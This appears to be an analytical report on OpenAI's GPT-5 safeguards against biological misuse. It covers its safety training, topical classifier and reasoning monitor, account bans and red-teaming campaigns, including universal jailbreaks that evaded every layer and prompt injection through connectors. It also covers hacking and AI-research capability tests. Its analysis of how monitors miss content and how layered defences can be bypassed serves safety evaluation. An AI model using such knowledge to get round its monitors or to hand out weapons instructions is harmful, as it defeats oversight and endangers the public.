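A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score is low. A refusal that points the user to a safer alternative counts as more helpful and can still get a high reward. For the virus question, the highest-reward answer explains in general terms what affects yields and leaves out the protocol. If the user says they intend to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy calls for the model to refuse to give even general information.

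Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 620 biology prompts, some of which only looked dangerous. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking was safer and more helpful than o3. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. An automated grader rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers.

But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety-training method. On the biology prompts, the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale, and its unsafe answers were less severe, but it was no safer overall than the model trained on refusals. Safe completions therefore probably made gpt-5-thinking more useful to biologists and its mistakes less serious, but its lower rate of unsafe answers may be due more to other improvements.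 Yuan and colleagues think stronger models learn safe completion better, which is plausible, but an experiment on small models cannot confirm it.

### The classifier and the reasoning monitor

OpenAI runs two automated checks in case the model doesn't follow its training. A small, fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor determines which category of the taxonomy the answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. They scan the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools and the final answer. In the virus example, the monitor should allow a general explanation but block a detailed protocol if the model writes one.

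OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the monitor, called Safety Reasoner, in more detail. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. It works directly from a written policy, so OpenAI can change the rules without training a new classifier. But it needs a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total, so OpenAI first runs a classifier that needs less.

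OpenAI also sometimes runs the monitor in the background to avoid delaying answers, but it did not specify how often it does this for biology in ChatGPT. For developers, it said it may withhold each answer to a flagged user until the monitor clears it, or it may check an answer while the model is still writing and cut it off. In the second case, a user could see part of a dangerous answer before it is blocked.

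OpenAI says the classifier and monitor cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including gpt-5-thinking-pro, and to gpt-5-thinking-mini. It made no such commitment for gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-nano. The protection a biology question received in ChatGPT could therefore depend on which model the router chose, and the router sent most questions to gpt-5-main. Leaving gpt-5-main out of the commitment is defensible if the model had too little knowledge of biology to be dangerous, but OpenAI published no biology results for it that would let anyone check this.

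Some monitoring also predates the High designation. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* described monitors on "all product surfaces with frontier models", and early versions of the whole set of safeguards already applied to o3. The safeguards on gpt-5-thinking were therefore stronger versions of those on o3.

### Bans, developers and vetted researchers

OpenAI can act against the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for dangerous biological information. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of misuse, and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, examine suspicious cases. OpenAI bans people it believes are trying to create a biological threat, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

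This is harder in the API, where OpenAI's customer is a developer who may serve thousands of people. GPT-5 was the first release to put a model designated High for biology in the API. OpenAI introduced an optional field, `safety_identifier`, where developers can send a stable code for each end user, such as a scrambled version of an email address. OpenAI can then block one person without cutting off the developer's whole product.

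The field remains optional. OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests, and ends its access if they continue beyond a set period, usually seven days. A week is short compared with the months in the threat model, but it is long enough to ask many questions. Blocking an individual works only if the developer stops that person from opening another account. OpenAI has some protection against developers who are themselves attackers, because it can require identity or payment information and looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. It also screens the answers it sends to customers whose contracts forbid it to store those answers.

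All these restrictions burden legitimate researchers. At launch, OpenAI was building a Life Science Research Special Access Program to give vetted customers detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weaponisation. The programme is for selected institutions with service agreements, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Students and independent scientists have no obvious way to get access. By 2026, organisations had two access routes. Vetted organisations can use OpenAI's mainline models, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and since September 2026 eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for a specialised model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

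### How often each layer failed

OpenAI measured the safety training without the classifier and monitor, using two sets of difficult prompts. Biology PhDs with red-teaming experience wrote the first set. The second resembles real traffic, heavily filtered so that mostly dual-use and weaponization requests remain. The score, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policy.

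| Test set | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red teamers' prompts | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
| Filtered, production-like prompts | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

On both sets, gpt-5-thinking failed less than half as often as o3. On the red teamers' prompts, the failure rates were 7.9% for gpt-5-thinking and 17.1% for o3. This is a real improvement, but the prompts came from a campaign against ChatGPT agent, and red teamers had adapted them to that product's weaknesses. A fixed set of old attacks will usually make a new model look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts to its own weaknesses.

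OpenAI reported recall and precision for the classifier and the monitor. Recall is the share of relevant content that a system catches, and precision is the share of the content it flags that is relevant.

| Component | Task | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topical classifier | Recognise biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Recognise weaponization or high-risk dual-use content in hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

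The classifier missed 4% of biology content. OpenAI had set its sensitivity to catch at least 95%, so the miss rate is largely a design choice. About a quarter of the content it flagged was not biology, but this does little harm because the monitor then checks flagged content more closely. OpenAI tested the classifier on content representative of ordinary traffic, using "synthetic" labels, which presumably means that the labels were generated by a model rather than a person.

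The monitor's errors are more serious. It missed 16% of the content it should have caught, and 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labeled each example. The monitor would probably miss less in ordinary use. Its precision there is harder to predict. Ordinary questions are easier to judge, but dangerous ones are far rarer, so even a low false-alarm rate across millions of harmless questions could produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

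Two months earlier, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that even 99% would not be sufficient and that "we basically need, like, near perfection". A recall of 83.8% is far below that standard, even allowing for the difficulty of the cases. But Heidecke was talking about the safeguards as a whole, and he expected human reviewers to catch what the automated systems missed. The more useful number would therefore be how often a dangerous answer gets past every layer.

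### Combining the layers

OpenAI did not publish that number, but its figures allow a rough illustration. On the red teamers' prompts, the safety training fails 7.9% of the time. To stop the resulting answer, the classifier must recognise it as biology and the monitor must then recognise it as dangerous. If the layers failed independently, the share of prompts that got past everything would be:

0.079 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

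With the failure rate of o3 in place of that of gpt-5-thinking, the result would be 3.3%.

At a rate of 1.5%, someone who sent 100 such prompts would have about a 79% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. But the monitor would catch about four of every five dangerous answers the model wrote, so an attacker who needed ten would trigger roughly 40 blocks on the way. OpenAI would have many chances to notice and ban the account, so the threat model's assumption of long, persistent questioning matters a lot.

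The layers are unlikely to fail independently. Wording that gets a question past the model's training, such as harmless-sounding vocabulary, may also mislead the monitor, another language model working from the same taxonomy. If the taxonomy wrongly classifies a piece of information as low-risk, the model will provide it and the monitor will allow it. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that defeats both would get repeated answers without triggering the 40 blocks in the example.

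The three figures also come from different test sets, so multiplying them isn't strictly valid. It would require the monitor's recall on the answers gpt-5-thinking gives when its training fails, and OpenAI measured recall on a different set. The true rate could be below 1.5%, because prompts from biology PhDs are probably easy to recognise as biology and the monitor runs at more than one point in a conversation. It could also be as high as 7.9%, if every prompt that got past the training also got past the monitor. The 1.5% is better read as an example of how the layers work together than as an estimate of the real failure rate.

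### What OpenAI did not test again

The classifier and monitor figures date from the release of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI used the same two components for GPT-5 and wrote that it therefore "did not conduct additional testing on these mitigations". That decision is defensible because the monitor evaluates text, and a dangerous protocol is equally dangerous whichever model writes it. Red teamers also attacked gpt-5-thinking with a version of the monitoring switched on.

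However, safe completions change the text the monitor has to classify. A model trained on them gives more partial answers than a model trained on refusals, which tends to either answer in full or refuse. Partial answers lie closer to the border between high-risk and low-risk content, where classification is hardest. Repeating the labelled test on answers from gpt-5-thinking would have shown whether this affected the monitor's accuracy.

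OpenAI's only reported trial of account enforcement also involved ChatGPT agent. OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its review process, which queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The trial showed that the process could identify people attacking the system intensively. An attacker who spread questions over months and several accounts would be harder to identify. OpenAI also did not report how long the bans took or how many innocent biologists the same rules would have caught.

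OpenAI did not fill these gaps in later releases. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that its monitor had identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks and that the final safeguards blocked the serious ones its testers had verified, but it gave no recall or precision for biology. It also adopted the same combination of classifier and reasoning monitor to guard against hacking.

### The novice quiz

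OpenAI ran one experiment, also using ChatGPT agent, on whether people without biological training could get dangerous help through the safeguards. After a trial run with experienced red teamers, a vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or technical fields other than biology. They had at least a day to get used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and one with the agent. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long answers about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. Graders gave partial credit for specificity and completeness.

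| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The agent's users scored 5.8 points higher on the abrin quiz and 0.9 points lower on the anthrax quiz. OpenAI had designed the experiment to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6, meaning that the two group averages differ by 0.6 times the typical spread of individual scores. Judging by the published margins of error, that is roughly 13 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz.

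OpenAI then tested whether the agent's effect was larger than 0.6 and found no evidence that it was (*p* = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). Values this close to 1 are also evidence against an effect that large, fairly good for abrin and strong for anthrax. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for these people and these questions.

A smaller benefit is still quite possible. On abrin, the margins of error allow for anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, which would put the score a third above the other group's. If the agent's true effect were half the size OpenAI was looking for, an experiment of this size would miss it more often than not, so finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none. As in the laboratory trial of novices, a moderate benefit could still count as "meaningful" help.

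The quiz also cannot show why the agent helped so little. Zhang and colleagues found that AI greatly improved novices' answers to difficult biology questions. The safeguards may have blocked that benefit here, which would be a success, or the agent may have been no better than a search engine for these questions. A third group using a helpful-only agent would have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI did not include one.

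In August, OpenAI cited this experiment to support its view that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers over several sessions. Each participant had the agent for only one of the two quizzes, which lasted an hour. In OpenAI's own threat model, someone keeps asking for weeks or months, but OpenAI published no experiment that gave novices that long.

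## Attempts to break the safeguards before and after release

Besides using fixed sets of prompts, OpenAI had people try to break the system's safeguards, changing their approach after each failure. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on this, some on an internal platform and others through the API or in ChatGPT. They focused on violent attacks, biological weapons, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content the model will read.

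It is unclear how many hours of testing went into biology. In August, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of testing across all topics. A month later, its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gave the same figure for tests of its biological safeguards. The biology campaigns with published hours total about 460 hours.

### Blind comparisons with o3

OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to try to get information from its models that would help someone plan a violent attack. They wrote to gpt-5-thinking and o3 in parallel, without knowing which was which. They rated gpt-5-thinking's answers as safer 65.1% of the time (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%).

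OpenAI called this a large effect, citing a Cohen's *h* of 0.61. Cohen's *h* measures the distance between two proportions, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. OpenAI got 0.61 by comparing the 65.1% with the 34.9% of ratings that favoured o3. If the 65.1% is instead compared with the 50% that two equally safe models would each receive, the value is about 0.31, which is closer to small than to medium. OpenAI's narrow interval implies thousands of ratings, but only 25 people gave them, and a different 25 might have judged differently.

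The testers preferred gpt-5-thinking partly because it gave less detail, which is an advantage when the subject is an attack. But this comparison does not show how often either model gave serious help. The biology monitor does not cover attacks with ordinary weapons, so the model's own training matters more for those.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison for biological weapons, with testers who had a PhD or were studying for one. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 60.0% of the time, with an interval of 53.2% to 66.9%, so the true advantage could be quite small. In a separate campaign, testers worked with one model at a time and tried to get the fullest possible answers on ten bioweapons topics. OpenAI scored the answers against rubrics, and the two models' scores were similar, though o3 often disclosed slightly more.

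The rubric campaign is more informative about danger because it measured how much people obtained. Its results suggest that the new safety training only modestly reduced what a determined expert could extract. GPT-5 was somewhat safer than o3, but o3 had no High designation, so the comparison does not show that the safeguards were sufficient for a High model.

### How much effort a biology jailbreak took

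Three other campaigns looked for jailbreaks that would produce biological weapons information. OpenAI hired 19 biology PhDs to attack gpt-5-thinking through the API for ten days. About half had attacked OpenAI's models this way before, and the others had backgrounds in computational biology. They shared discoveries as they worked. FAR.AI also worked through the API, while Gray Swan opened the ten rubrics to participants on its public platform.

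| Campaign | Effort | What the testers obtained | What the other safeguards would have done, according to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 biology PhDs | About 380 hours | 46 reported jailbreaks, 3 with information of practical use for a weapon | Monitor would have blocked all 3 |
| Gray Swan | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes (0.98%) | Monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 that OpenAI reviewed |
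| FAR.AI | 80 hours in one week | One general jailbreak past some of the layers, and one potential bypass of the monitoring that badly degraded the answers | The general jailbreak would have led to action against the account |

The PhDs needed about eight hours per report and about 127 hours per answer of practical use. Most of their reports contained something that broke OpenAI's policy, so the model's training failed fairly regularly when experts tried to break it, but the model's answers were rarely specific enough to act on.

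The monitor would have blocked all three useful answers, but this is weak evidence of its reliability. Even a monitor with the 83.8% recall from OpenAI's test on hard cases would catch all three 59% of the time.

The Gray Swan results are better evidence. OpenAI sorted the 277 successes into six groups and reviewed ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of these 60 answers, and OpenAI concluded that the other two were grading errors and not dangerous. At its accuracy on the hard test, the monitor would have missed about nine of the 58. The results partly fill a gap in OpenAI's other measurements because gpt-5-thinking itself gave these answers when its training failed. But the 58 cases aren't independent tests, since they came from six groups of similar jailbreaks, and the monitor might have performed differently on another kind.

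The system also blocked Gray Swan's participants about once every four messages, which supports OpenAI's expectation that persistent attackers would reveal themselves.

FAR.AI found no attack that evaded every layer of the safeguards and produced high-quality answers. It thought the monitor and some of the model's refusals improved on earlier systems, but it identified brittle components. OpenAI said it was working to address some of these weaknesses and would strengthen the system after release.

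### Prompt injection and Microsoft's exercise

The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker as in a biology jailbreak. For example, ChatGPT might read an email containing hidden instructions and follow them. Banning accounts does little to stop these attacks, because the account belongs to the victim.

Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for such weaknesses in ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. They reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI considered notable. OpenAI changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before the release, but left some known problems open and planned further work on them. Gray Swan also ran its own prompt-injection benchmark, on which gpt-5-thinking resisted attacks better than any other model tested.

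Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that also sells its models, ran the broadest exercise. More than 70 of its security and safety experts attacked several checkpoints of gpt-5-thinking over several weeks, and automated tools added almost a million conversations. They covered 18 areas of harm in three groups:

- frontier harms, such as malware, weapons, deception and autonomy
- harmful content, such as sexual or violent material, misinformation and leaks of private information
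- psychosocial harms, such as emotional dependency, bad advice and poor responses in a crisis

Microsoft judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 in the first two groups. The model usually refused to write working attack code, and simple, generic jailbreaks rarely worked. More elaborate attacks sometimes succeeded, but they took a lot of effort and generally produced material of moderate severity, comparable to what existing models would give. Attempts to obtain explicit hate speech, graphic violence or sexual content involving children almost always failed. OpenAI reported these conclusions without success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the attacks worked.

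Gpt-5-thinking was weaker in the third group. Microsoft found that it could do better at recognising and responding to some situations in which a person appears to be in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI had found the same in its earlier models. Unlike help with a bioweapon, this failure can occur in an ordinary conversation, without anyone trying to break the safeguards. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem before it made GPT-5 the default.

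### What the American and British governments found

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had early access to gpt-5-thinking under a newly signed agreement that covers testing before and after release. OpenAI did not report what CAISI found.

OpenAI did describe CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent. CAISI had early access to that product too, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. Earlier testing had missed these serious flaws, but OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

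UK AISI, its British counterpart, had much deeper access. It began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with roughly weekly meetings between the two teams. According to OpenAI, the institute received:

- prototypes of the safeguards and helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the monitor's chain of thought, which shows why it allows or blocks an answer
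- the option of switching off individual safeguards, including account bans

This let the British team find weaknesses much faster than an outsider could. The team filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including several universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems and configuration errors that let harmful content pass in or out unchecked. OpenAI corrected the configuration errors, retrained parts of its classifiers and fixed problems in how it enforced bans.

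UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the results of most of them, but one attack evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI described this attack as "being patched" in the system card it published on the day of the release. Its September account lists the kinds of repairs it made but does not confirm that they stopped this attack.

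OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would trigger many flags and eventually lose their account. According to OpenAI, UK AISI agreed and thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger over the months of testing. The argument is reasonable for the person who invents an attack but much less convincing for anyone who receives a finished one. An attack that evades every layer may raise no flags when someone else uses it, and banning the inventor does not stop others from using a method that is already circulating.

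### What these campaigns can establish

Red teaming measures how much effort it takes to find a bypass. It cannot show that no bypass exists, and a short campaign cannot show that bypasses are very rare. If a team as skilled as FAR.AI's found a complete, high-quality bypass every 27 hours on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 80 hours. FAR.AI's result is therefore consistent with anything from a nearly unbreakable system to one that a good team could break in several days.

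Far more people could also try to break the safeguards after release. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users spent an hour trying, they would put in 7,000 hours, more than all the testing before release. Most would be far less skilled than the testers, and many would run into message limits or bans. But if even one of them found a method that worked, they could publish it for others to use.

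OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after the release. It considered the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who tried might lose their accounts, and it expected to learn of public discoveries and fix them quickly. The campaigns are fairly good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find. The last reason depends on how OpenAI responded after August, and fixing public jailbreaks doesn't protect against someone who keeps one secret.

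### Tests by outsiders after the release

At least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5 soon after its release, according to SC Media. CyberScoop reported that the red-teaming company SPLX had run more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model within five days, and that researchers were finding weaknesses OpenAI had already fixed in older models.

These reports do not necessarily contradict Microsoft's favourable verdict, because "GPT-5" can mean several models, some more resistant to attack than others. In OpenAI's own test with known jailbreaks, the attacks succeeded against gpt-5-thinking 0.1% to 0.5% of the time and against gpt-5-main 2.2% to 6.6% of the time, depending on the type of harm. Before the release, outsiders had mainly attacked gpt-5-thinking. Security companies also have a commercial interest in finding flaws, and a jailbreak that produces something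 forbidden does not show that one could get useful weapons instructions past the biology monitor.

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) gives a clearer comparison because its reporters used the same jailbreak on several models. They asked about explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other harms.

| Model | How often the jailbreak worked |
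| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (models anyone can download) | 97.2% (243 of 250) |

The GPT-5 result is encouraging, although twenty refusals are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The 49% for GPT-5-mini is more troubling. ChatGPT switched free users to a mini model once they reached their message limit, so the heaviest free users would often have been using one.

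ChatGPT had two mini models, and the name NBC News used could refer to either. One of them, gpt-5-thinking-mini, had scored slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's fixed biology prompts. If that was the model the reporters broke, the result would show that scores on such prompts are a poor guide to how a model handles a new attack. OpenAI had not promised any biology monitoring for the other, gpt-5-main-mini, and it reported no red-teaming campaign against either model.

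The result combines many kinds of harm, so it is not a failure rate for biology. A successful jailbreak also doesn't guarantee a usable answer. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about bioweapons for NBC News. She found individual steps that appeared correct but seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together.

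NBC News reported the jailbreak to OpenAI after the company called for vulnerability reports in August. When the story appeared in October, the jailbreak still seemed to work on several of OpenAI's models. The latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok had all resisted it when asked about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI was slower to fix at least the smaller models than it had assumed in its case for release.

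OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). Testing began on 16 September, almost six weeks after the release, and was open only to vetted applicants, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything they found. The agreement keeps working attacks private, but it also means the bounty has added almost nothing to the public evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI turned a later version of the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). The increase could mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI wanted more people to look.

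### Documented misuse

People have used ChatGPT while planning real violence, but most of the known cases provide little evidence about GPT-5. Mother Jones (2026) lists several attacks since 2025 by people who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan violence or dwell on grievances, including a bombing in Las Vegas and a stabbing at a school in Finland, both before GPT-5's release. In the magazine's own test, ChatGPT produced a day-by-day training plan for a shooting. The article appeared in May 2026, three months after OpenAI retired the GPT-5 models from ChatGPT, so the plan probably came from a successor. According to Inc., Indian authorities arrested a doctor accused of plotting an attack with a plant toxin and recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT gave him anything he needed.

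The most relevant evidence is a July 2026 investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, and some received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, points out that the *Journal*'s account strongly implies these were ordinary users, not hired testers.

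*챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, reports that specialists in biology and counterterrorism also thought some answers were precise enough to help someone kill. But the number of dangerous answers is not public, and nobody has established whether the users were planning attacks or testing the chatbot. Novices in the laboratory trial often failed even with a model's help, which is another reason for caution, though making a poison may well be easier than making a virus.

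OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the questions were about poisons, which may explain part of the failure. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology covers only self-replicating agents, which excludes poisons. The monitor may therefore have allowed answers about toxins unless it classified the questions as weaponization. The answers could also have come from one of the faster models, for which OpenAI had not promised a monitor, or from a model released after GPT-5.

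Some of the failure may also have resulted from a choice. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. The Decoder also repeats the *Journal*'s claim that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI continuing to designate later models as High, unless the claim refers to a separate internal rating.

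Before the release, OpenAI claimed that if a dangerous answer reached a malicious user, it would detect this and respond before the misuse led to severe harm. The *Journal*'s findings partly support that claim, since OpenAI identified the users and suspended their accounts, and no known mass-casualty attack followed. But the users still had the instructions they had received, and OpenAI reported none of them to the authorities, though the law did not require it to. One user had reportedly suggested, while asking about a toxin, that the toxin could be used to harm their family.

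## Hacking and AI-research tests that fell below the High threshold

OpenAI classified GPT-5 below High in both cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so its framework required no special safeguards against hacking before the release. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate either entire cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets or the work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI did not apply the precaution it took in biology to these two categories, so the classification depends on how well low test scores can show that the model lacks an ability.

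### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges at high-school, college and professional level, covering websites, compiled programs, network services and cryptography. Solutions to the college and professional challenges had to chain at least two steps and go beyond textbook examples. OpenAI gave each model a Linux computer with common hacking tools and 16 attempts per challenge, and scored the results as pass@12 (at least one success in 12 tries).

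On these challenges, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini scored about the same as each other and no better than earlier models. ChatGPT agent scored highest on the college-level challenges, and o3 scored highest on the professional-level ones. The models may have seen solutions to some of these public challenges in training, but that would raise their scores, so it cannot explain the lack of progress.

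### The cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, from planning to reaching a set goal. OpenAI used five scenarios, three of them new, and gave each model 30 tries per scenario. The model received only the goal and a login key, plus a rough plan in the tries with hints. The main score was again pass@12, for the tries without hints.

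Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios. ChatGPT agent and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved only the simplest one, Simple Privilege Escalation. ChatGPT agent solved it once in 30 tries, and gpt-5-thinking-mini solved it twice. The gap between the two GPT-5 models was much clearer with hints.

| Scenario | Difficulty | gpt-5-thinking, with hints | gpt-5-thinking-mini, with hints |
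| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Privilege Escalation: gain greater access rights in a small network | Light | Solved infrequently | Solved consistently |
| Azure SSRF: get from a faulty web server to a protected machine | Light | Solved infrequently | Solved a few times |
| Basic C2: set up remote control of an isolated machine | Light | Not solved | Solved a few times |
| Taint Shared Content: combine several simple weaknesses in sequence | Light | Not solved | No solution reported |
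| Online Retailer: break into a web shop and move through its network | Medium | Not solved | Solved, for the first time by any model |

Pass@12 magnifies small differences. By the usual formula, one success in 30 tries gives a score of 40%, and two give 65%. Chance alone could easily produce the gap between two successes and none, so the results without hints are weak evidence that the mini model was better. The results with hints are much stronger evidence, because the mini model clearly did better on three of the five scenarios.

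A score of zero also doesn't rule out occasional success. A model that fails 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%, and at that rate an attacker with 12 tries would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. ChatGPT agent, for example, failed all 16 tries at Simple Privilege Escalation in July, then succeeded once in 30 tries in August. The evidence is firmer for gpt-5-thinking, which failed all 150 tries across the five scenarios. That suggests an average success rate below about 2%.

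### Why the smaller model did better

OpenAI thought the likely explanation was that gpt-5-thinking typically produced shorter solutions than gpt-5-thinking-mini. If so, the larger model may have stopped too early rather than lacked hacking knowledge, and an attacker who got it to keep working might have obtained better results than OpenAI did. OpenAI could have tested this by pushing gpt-5-thinking to work for longer, but it reported no such experiment.

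The anomaly is a problem for any evaluation that tests only the flagship model and assumes the smaller ones are weaker. OpenAI included smaller models in its own hacking tests, but the outside testers concentrated on gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI called the mini model's results "technically impressive" but still classified the whole GPT-5 series below High. The one scenario the mini model solved alone required little planning or depth of skill, and it needed substantial help with the others. The classification is reasonable, since High requires a model to automate operations against harder targets than these.

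### Pattern Labs' evaluation

Pattern Labs, an outside company, tested gpt-5-thinking on 36 hacking challenges, allowing up to 50 rounds of interaction with the target in each. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium and none of the 4 hard. Its average success rate was 51% at evading detection, 49% at attacking simulated networks and 35% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

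Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker limited help, and that it met neither of the two conditions for High. But there were only four hard challenges, and a model that could solve a third of such problems would fail all four about 20% of the time.

Pattern Labs also found that gpt-5-thinking clearly improved on o3, whereas OpenAI had found the two models comparable. According to OpenAI's summary, gpt-5-thinking solved several challenges that o3 had failed, did better on those that both could solve, and made significant progress on some hard ones without finishing them. The results probably differ because Pattern Labs' challenges varied more in difficulty. A test cannot measure partial progress when nearly every model scores zero, as on the cyber range without hints.

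OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) later described the limits of the company's hacking tests. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along a preset path. The cyber range has no defenders to notice and stop the model, and fewer distractions than a real network. OpenAI concluded that a model must excel at these tests to count as High, but that excelling does not prove it is High.

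These limits strengthen the case for classifying gpt-5-thinking below High. Without hints, it failed every scenario on OpenAI's range, even though nobody was defending the network. It completed some of Pattern Labs' simulated network attacks but solved none of the hard challenges, so it was unlikely to automate whole operations against hardened targets. There is less evidence on its ability to discover vulnerabilities, and it comes mostly from public puzzles and from Pattern Labs' challenges, on which the model succeeded about a third of the time.

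### Tests of AI research

For AI self-improvement, where High means the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, OpenAI ran six tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 477 real problems in software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site | gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce changes that OpenAI employees made to internal code | gpt-5-thinking |
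| MLE-bench | Earn at least a bronze medal in 30 past machine-learning competitions | ChatGPT agent, 9% |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete commercially valuable programming tasks | ChatGPT agent |
| PaperBench | Replicate 10 AI research papers from scratch | gpt-5-thinking |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explain 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day | gpt-5-thinking, 2% |

OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking showed "modest improvement" on all of these tests. ChatGPT agent still had the best score on two of them, so the phrase cannot mean an improvement over every earlier model.

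The tests measure different parts of a research engineer's job. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-5-thinking scored 74.9% on the version OpenAI used for its launch post. But in both SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI PRs, someone has already decided what needs changing and written tests that check whether the change works. In MLE-bench, the model gets a graphics processor and usually 24 hours to design and train a machine-learning system. PaperBench requires more independence, since the model has to understand a paper's contribution, write the code and run the experiments. Graders then mark the work against a detailed list of smaller tasks.

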